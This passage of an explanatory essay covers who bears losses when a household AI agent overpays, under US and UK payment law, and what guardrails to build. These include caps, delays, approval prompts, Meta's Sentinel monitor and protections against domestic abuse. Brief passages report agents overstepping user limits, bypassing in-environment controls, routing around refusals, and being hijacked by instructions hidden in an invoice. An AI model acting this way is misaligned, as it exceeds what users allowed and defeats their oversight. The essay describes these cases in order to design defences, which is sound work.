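If a thief had taken the $900, Ben could therefore have limited his loss to $50 by calling the bank promptly. He may lose far more to his own agent, because these limits apply only to an "unauthorized" transfer. Regulation E defines this as a transfer that someone other than the customer initiates without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the customer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer has given the card or code, unless the customer has already told the bank that the person may no longer use it.

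The official commentary applies this exception to people who go beyond what the customer allowed. If Ben lends his brother a bank card to take out $90 and his brother takes out $900, Ben bears the loss. Ben's agent seems to be in the same position as his brother. To protect himself against further payments, Ben has to tell the bank, not just the agent, that he has withdrawn the agent's permission.

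### Does software count as a person?

Lawyers disagree about how settled this is. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, considers the position between customer and bank largely settled. In its view, someone who hands over his login to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows, unless he has told the bank that he withdrew permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, calls the application of these rules uncertain and says only that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. Paridon also treated the question as open.

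The doubt comes from the word "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither. This might look like good news for Ben, because the exception covers only a person to whom he gave access. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person, so removing the agent from one part of the rule removes it from the other. There are three ways to read the payment:

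- If the agent is only Ben's instrument, then Ben made the transfer himself, and it wasn't unauthorised.
- If the provider made the transfer through its software, a person did initiate it, but Ben gave that person access.
- If nobody initiated it, no person other than Ben did, so the definition isn't met.

Ben bears the loss under every reading of the law. His best argument against this would be that he never gave the provider his login, only a token that allowed payments of up to $100, so the $900 went through without any access he had provided. No court seems to have ruled on this argument.

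The case is harder if someone hijacks the agent, for example by hiding an instruction in an invoice that makes it send $900 to a criminal. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that language models sometimes fail to distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read. Here someone other than Ben started the payment, and Ben hadn't given that person any access to his account. The bank could still argue that the transfer came through the login Ben gave his agent. The AI AGENT Act doesn't specify who should bear such losses.

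### Cards and voluntary protections

Ben would have more options if the agent had paid by credit card. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a card payment is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority means that Ben led others to believe the agent could act for him, so the phrase arguably covers an agent that overspends. But the Act also lets him dispute a charge for goods or services that he didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The plumber agreed to do $90 worth of work, so Ben would have a good case.

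He would have a weaker one if the agent had bought a $900 drill instead of a $90 drill, since the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Goodwin expects some customers who simply regret a purchase to claim there was a problem with delivery. When they succeed, the shop usually bears the loss, not the bank. Large shops can pass this risk on to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones may have to absorb it.

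Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard go further than the law requires and generally promise that cardholders will pay nothing, rather than up to $50, for unauthorised purchases. This doesn't solve Ben's problem, because the promise still covers only unauthorised payments. Visa also has rules for payments by agents. A company that offers such an agent must register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. These rules might have stopped the $900 payment, and they would help Ben prove what he had asked for, but they don't themselves give him a refund.

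An agent could also choose a payment method with fewer protections. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for low fees may use new payment systems, some based on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value. Ben might save a dollar in fees but lose his right to dispute the payment. The association's members earn fees from the cards they issue, so it has a reason to worry about competitors. Still, an agent that compares only prices would ignore the right to dispute a payment, which Ben would notice only when he needed it.

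Ben may also be able to undo the purchase. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which can let people cancel a transaction if an automated system gave them no chance to prevent or correct a mistake. Greenwood suggests this could help users of AI agents. But the law was written for someone who makes a mistake while using another party's system, such as typing 10 instead of 1 in an online shop. It fits less well when Ben's own agent makes the mistake.

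### The position in Britain

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way he had agreed with his bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer loses at most £35. If Ben lived in London and his agent sent £900 instead of £90, he could say that he never consented to £900. The bank would reply that it received the right login and code, which is how he had agreed to give consent.

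British customers also risk more by sharing a password. In Britain, a customer who is grossly negligent with login details can lose the whole amount, whereas American banks can't increase a customer's liability for carelessness. Paying by credit card gives some protection, because the card company shares the seller's liability for most purchases between £100 and £30,000. That applies only if the seller broke the contract or misled the buyer, and the drill shop did neither.

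The Treasury, which is responsible for this legislation, set out plans to reform it in its National Payments Vision of November 2024. They include letting the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, replace the detailed rules on how banks check that a payment comes from the customer. At present the customer often has to give two kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint. An agent can't give a fingerprint, so to accommodate agents the new rules would have to specify when the customer's advance approval is enough and who pays if the agent exceeds it.

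### Claims against the provider

If the bank and the plumber won't return the $810, the user can seek it only from the provider. Goodwin regards this as the real legal risk because no statute settles it. Courts would have to look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

The $900 payment is an easy case on the facts, since nobody asked for it. Most disputes would concern something the user never mentioned. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that he obviously wanted a connection he could make, while the provider could argue that the user should have told the agent how long he needed.

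Even in the easy case, the provider's terms of service may limit what it has to pay Ben. The AI AGENT Act would stop a provider from using its terms to escape its duties, but it doesn't divide losses among users, shops, platforms and providers.

There is a good argument for making the provider pay when its agent exceeds a limit the user set. Unlike Ben, the provider can test and improve the agent. It can also spread the cost. Losing $810 could make Ben miss the rent, but if an agent made a mistake like this once in 10,000 payments, refunding that amount each time would cost the provider about 8 cents per payment.

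Providers could fairly object that users would become careless, or would claim to have set limits they never set. One answer to carelessness, taken from the existing rules on theft, is to let the user bear the first $50 of a loss. A stored record of the limit that neither side could alter later would deal with most false claims.

Half of the missing $810 belongs to Ana. She didn't give the agent a login, but Ben was entitled to use the account, so the bank would probably treat his permission as enough. She also has no contract with the provider. A refund law would have to let either account holder make the claim. Otherwise, Ana could recover her money only if Ben chose to ask for it.

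## Guardrails in the agent's design

A refund law would help Ben and Ana only after the $810 was gone. If the payment connection had blocked payments over $100, the agent could not have sent $900, however badly it misread the bill. This limit would have been a guardrail, a feature that restricts what an agent can do or what someone can do with it. Some guardrails protect the household from the agent or its provider, and others protect Ana and her mother from Ben.

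### Access, caps and delays

The simplest guardrail gives the agent only the access a task needs and removes it when the task ends. To compare electricity tariffs, Ben's agent needs his latest bill, but not two years of bank transactions or control of his front-door lock. Narrow access limits both the damage from a mistake or a stolen login and what the provider learns. But Ben has to grant access again for each new task, and after ten requests he may well grant everything permanently.

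Where a limit is enforced also matters. Microsoft warns that an agent can bypass a control inside the environment where it works. A cap that the bank or card company enforces still works if the agent forgets it, unlike Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent.

A spending cap needs to cover totals as well as single payments. With only a limit of $100 per payment, the agent could still send the plumber $900 in nine parts. A daily cap makes the worst case easy to calculate:

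Largest loss before anyone notices = daily cap × days between checks

If the cap is $200 a day and Ben checks the account every Sunday, the agent can lose $1,400 in a week. A weekly cap of $300 would limit the loss to $300, but it would also block the rent, so the household needs exceptions for particular bills. In the steering experiments, a price limit also worked better than asking for a cheap flight. Caps do less to limit power inside the home, because if Ben alone sets the cap, he can use it against Ana.

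A delay before an action that can't be undone gives people time to catch a mistake. For example, when Ben approves a payment of more than $500, it leaves the account 24 hours later unless he or Ana cancels it. Deletions can work the same way. If Yue's agent had only been able to move messages to a folder that emptied after 30 days, she could have restored them all. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud.

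A delay is a nuisance when a pipe has burst and the plumber wants a deposit, so people should still be able to make the payment themselves. A delay also fails if nobody reads the notice, or if a scammer keeps calling until the delay ends. No study seems to have tested delays in household agents. The case for delays is that few large payments are urgent and that victims rarely recover money they have sent to a criminal.

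### How carefully people approve requests

An approval step works only if the person considers what they are approving. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, approved about 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they gave each prompt less attention as the number grew. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of people who work in software, gives more reason for concern because participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the check when they were short of time.

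In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

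That is plausible for programmers, who often watch the agent work and can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It is less reassuring for Ben, who uses an agent so he doesn't have to watch. Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions in a wider sample were irreversible. But nearly half of that sample was software work, and a household agent that pays people and sends messages could take irreversible actions much more often.

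Better prompts seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way the last step didn't reveal. In one example, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless.

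| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

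Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The best prompt took twice as long as the shortest one. At 33 seconds each, 20 requests a day would take Ben 11 minutes, and he probably wouldn't keep that up. Three would take less than two minutes. He may also be less alert than the volunteers, because half of their requests were bad and nearly all of his will be fine.

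Users could cut the number of prompts by writing rules in advance, but this can let more unwanted actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these actions. Another group, who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, blocked about 40%.

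The second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent often had to request their permission, and they agreed more often than the first group. When it asked to read private messages, 17 of 23 people said yes, compared with 12 of 34 in the first group. This is surprising, because the people most opposed had presumably already chosen "never". Perhaps writing rules made the others feel protected. Yan didn't test that explanation, and the last recruits all joined the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. Still, the result suggests that designers should build in a few firm prohibitions and not rely on users to choose them.

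*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and asks a person about the rest. It sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could reverse them. Ben's agent could add milk to the shopping list without asking, but it would have to ask before paying someone new and could never change the bank password. If nobody answers a request, the agent should wait, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends.

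Users also need a way to specify how much a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents often look for another route after a user denies permission. If Ben refuses a $200 bicycle from one shop, the agent may find one elsewhere. He needs separate buttons for "not this one" and "don't buy a bicycle".

Another way to reduce prompts is to let the agent work freely in a sealed-off space, known as a sandbox. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A household agent could compare insurance policies in a sandbox, but a payment can only take effect outside it.

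### Muse's Sentinel

If the agent asks fewer questions, something else has to check the actions it takes without asking. In Muse, a second agent called Sentinel does this. According to Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse*, Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but separately from it, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Meta also promises a "complete audit trail" of what Muse has done and plans to do. The plans may be more useful than the record of past actions, because Ben can still cancel them.

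The announcement doesn't give Sentinel's detection rate for bad actions, but researchers have tested similar checkers. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent's rate of unsafe results fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. In Yan's study, an AI model reviewed each action first for a third group of participants. The model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A checker is therefore much less useful if it only refers problems to a person.

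Sentinel has had mixed results. After Meta's staff complained about an unauthorised booking in November, it was unclear whether Sentinel had let the booking through or an earlier permission had covered it. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had reported it to Meta. Sentinel runs on that machine alongside the agent, so a break-in might put both at risk.

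A checker like Sentinel protects users from the agent's mistakes but hardly from the provider, because Meta makes both programs. If Meta told Muse to favour shops that pay a fee, Sentinel could treat the result as an ordinary purchase. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. A checker from another company would be more independent, but that company would also have to see the household's data. A legal duty of loyalty seems more promising than a second program for dealing with conflicts of interest.

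### Protecting people who don't control the settings

Sentinel asks Ben for permission, even when the action affects Ana. Engineers often look for such problems through threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong with a system and how to respond. *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) applies this method to an imaginary smart lock, with an abusive partner as the attacker. The lock's owners can see when everyone comes and goes and can remove their access, while its guests can only lock and unlock the door. An abuser with an owner's account could also unlock the door shortly before his partner gets home, to make her think she forgot to lock it.

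IBM's *Coercive Control Resistant Design* (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019) sets out five themes for designers: diversity, privacy and choice, security and data, gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory), and technical ability. In one invented example, Alex secretly buys clothes through an account he shares with Lana. The app notifies her, and she restricts his money for a week. In another, Rob keeps turning up the heating while Angus turns it down from his phone, until Rob wonders whether he ever touched it. If the system displayed who last changed the temperature, Rob would know what had happened, and a manual override would let him get warm.

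Four guardrails for a household agent follow from this work:

- **Separate accounts.** Each adult has their own login and a private conversation with the agent. Ana can then ask about money or look for help without Ben reading her questions. This takes more effort to set up, and it fails if he knows her password.
- **Equal notice of monitoring.** Everyone can see what the agent records about them and who looks at it. Slupska and Tanczer suggest telling other users when someone checks the log. This could stop Ben from checking out of habit, but an abuser may want Ana to know that he is watching.
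- **Joint consent.** Both account holders must agree before the agent gets access to their savings or a higher spending limit. This prevents Ben from deciding alone, but decisions take longer and one partner can obstruct the other.
- **No lockout by one person.** Neither partner can cut off the other's access to the door or to shared money. This takes a strong threat away from Ben. But if Ana has good reason to keep him out, it also slows her down.

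The evidence for these guardrails is mostly qualitative. Slupska and Tanczer based their model on interviews and other accounts from survivors and support workers, but they didn't test the proposed changes. The IBM team says it has no special expertise in domestic abuse. The proposals are more convincing as a list of problems to look for than as proven solutions.

Even with separate accounts, Ben's agent can still learn about Ana from his mailbox. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, describes the same risk for the friends and relatives of Muse's users. So the agent would also need a rule against compiling a profile of another adult in the home.

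Slupska and Tanczer also propose letting the company remove an owner when a domestic abuse court orders it. They accept that companies lack the experience and authority to judge such disputes themselves, especially if both partners allege abuse. A court order solves that problem, but Ana might need access to the house before she could get one.

### Leaving without alerting the administrator

Burne James and colleagues say that leaving an abuser is the most dangerous time for a victim, but their checklist recommends notifying all users of changes to a shared service. Slupska and Tanczer want the lock to have a reset button that sends everyone a final "good-bye" message. The message would prevent an abuser from resetting the lock secretly, but it would also alert him if his partner reset it.

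One answer is to treat Ana's own information differently from control over shared things. The agent doesn't announce it when she stops sharing her location or calendar, but it tells everyone who lives there when she changes who can open the front door. Ben may still notice that her calendar has gone blank.

Private accounts help more if every adult has one from the start, because having one then reveals nothing. Chayn's *It's something else*, a guide for people facing abuse, suggests setting up a new email address and a separate bank account. Ana could do both and leave the old arrangements running until she was safe. The agent shouldn't suggest in the shared calendar that she open a bank account, or send the confirmation to Ben's phone.

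A quiet exit can also cause harm. Ben might be an honest husband who relies on the agent to know who is collecting his mother-in-law from the clinic. If Ana has left the calendar without telling him, nobody may turn up. The agent could tell him, without saying why, that the appointment has no driver.

### Keeping the household able to leave

A provider has less leverage if the household can take its information with it and manage without the agent for a while. In the earlier switching calculation, Ben's provider could overcharge him by up to $75 a month. That limit would fall to $55 if an export preserved everything the agent had learned.

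A useful export would include the original messages, a file of facts in a fixed format that another agent can import, and a plain list of bills and appointments that a person can read. Ben should try importing the file into another agent before he needs to. But a single file about the whole household would be very valuable to a thief, and Ben could use it to search Ana's private information. Each person's export should therefore contain their own information and the shared records, but not anyone else's private conversations.

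A manual fallback keeps essential things working without the agent. Ana needs an ordinary door key, the heating needs a dial, and her mother needs an alarm on her pill box. These fallbacks reduce Ben's power as well as the provider's, and they cost little. They fail mostly through neglect, for example if the alarm's battery runs out or nobody remembers who has the spare key. Makers also need to build the fallback before they run short of money, as the closure of Moxie's company showed.

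Providers should also have to give notice before they withdraw an agent. Ninety days might be enough for a household to export its records and set up a replacement. But a bankrupt company may be unable to give that much notice, and a provider that suspects fraud sometimes has to act at once. In a suspected fraud, the provider could stop payments to anyone new but leave regular bills, reminders and the export running. This would reduce the provider's leverage, because Ben could dispute a charge without fearing he would miss the rent.

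Households could also practise running the home without the agent, perhaps for one weekend every three months. They would soon find out which bills nobody had written down. Nobody seems to have tested this at home, but in experiments, people who had used AI help often did worse once it was gone. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, partly because it feared that constant use of automatic systems was weakening their skills. Practice takes time, and Ben should do his share of the chores that weekend, or Ana will probably end up doing them.

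### When guardrails conflict

A private channel can protect Ana from Ben, but it can also hide the theft of her mother's money. OpenUK's page on *Designing tech to defeat coercive behaviour and domestic abuse* argues that the IBM principles apply equally to relationships between carers and older or disabled people. Chayn's guide warns about relatives who take over someone's benefit accounts and carers who manage funds without consent. Ana's mother needs privacy from such people, but if one of them persuades her to send money through her private channel, nobody else in the home will know, and she may forget the payment.

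The two women need different arrangements. Ana can look for help when something is wrong, but her mother may not remember that anything happened, so her mother's statements should still go to someone she has chosen outside the home.

Shared bank accounts raise a similar problem. NZ Herald reports that IBM's Lesley Nuttall suggests companies limit transaction data to individual users even if they share an account. This would keep Ben from questioning Ana about a $14 lunch, but it would also hide from her that he had gambled away $3,000. An agent could show each partner their own purchases, both partners' monthly totals, and every payment above $500. Both can still get the full statement from the bank, so this design mainly prevents instant, effortless monitoring.

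Requiring both partners to approve every purchase gives each of them a veto, so Ben could stop Ana from buying a train ticket. The requirement should therefore apply only to the agent, leaving Ana free to pay with her own card or log in at the bank, whatever Ben has told the agent. Either partner should be able to stop the agent from using their joint account, but both should have to agree before it restarts. Ben could abuse this by stopping the agent the day before an important bill is due, so bills they have already agreed on should still be paid.

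A complete audit trail is also surveillance. Ana could use it to help prove what Ben had done, but Ben could also use it to find out that she had asked the agent about women's refuges. A better design would keep one log of shared money and changes to shared settings, which nobody could edit, and a separate private log for each person, which that person could delete.

Keeping the provider from reading a user's data can also make it harder to help Ana. Meta plans a version of Muse that encrypts the user's data with a key only the user holds. This would reduce Meta's power over Ben. But if only Ben held the key, Meta couldn't give Ana the record of what he had done with their joint account, even if a court ordered it. Shared records would need a key that both of them hold.

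### Permissions for Ana, Ben and her mother

Suppose that Ana's mother has chosen her friend Joan to receive her statements. The household could then set up its agent like this:

| | What the agent does without asking | What needs approval | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint account | Pays agreed bills and spends up to $200 a week on groceries | Ana or Ben approves any other payment up to $500. Both approve anything larger, which then waits 24 hours | Ana and Ben see totals, large payments and changes to settings |
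| Ana's and Ben's own accounts | Only what the owner has allowed | The owner approves everything else | The owner |
| Her mother's account | Pays her usual bills and carries out her requests up to $100 | She confirms anything larger. Above $500, she confirms again two days later | Her mother, and Joan through a monthly statement |
| Messages | Reads the mailbox of the person who connected it, for that person's own tasks | That person approves each message before it goes out | That person |
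| Front door | Locks it at eleven at night | A resident unlocks it with their own phone or key | Nobody gets a record of who came home |
| Heating | Keeps it between 18 and 21 degrees | Anyone can change it at the dial | Everyone sees the last change |
| Tablets | Reminds her mother | She decides whether to take them | Her mother, and Ana if her mother agrees |

Ana and Ben would now both have to approve the $900 for the plumber, and each would have another day to notice the extra zero. Ana's mother could place her $50 bet at once, but the $2,000 for her grandson would wait two days. Ben could no longer get a list of the evenings when Ana came home late, because the lock wouldn't store one.

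This arrangement still has weaknesses. The agent could spend $200 a week on groceries nobody wants, and two tired people could both approve the $900. If Ana is afraid of Ben, she may approve whatever he asks her to. The settings can't prevent that, but having her own account and door key would make it somewhat easier for her to refuse or leave.

Designers could reasonably disagree about what should happen when Ana's mother wants to stop sending statements to Joan. One design would stop them as soon as she asked, because it is her money and supported decision-making means little if she can't turn down the support. She may have fallen out with Joan, or Joan may be the one pressing her for money, in which case a delay would give Joan more time to do so.

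Another design would wait a week, ask her again and let Joan know before stopping the statements. A scammer who heard about the statements would tell her to switch them off, and with her poor memory she might not recall why she had wanted them. The delay would give Joan a chance to call her.

Ana's mother could choose between these designs when she sets up the statements. If she wanted the delay, she could also name a second friend to hear about the change instead of Joan. If she made no choice, the designer would have to pick a default. Stopping the statements at once seems better for someone who can still explain why she wants them stopped, because the large payments would still wait two days. A designer who had seen many older people lose their savings might well choose the delay.
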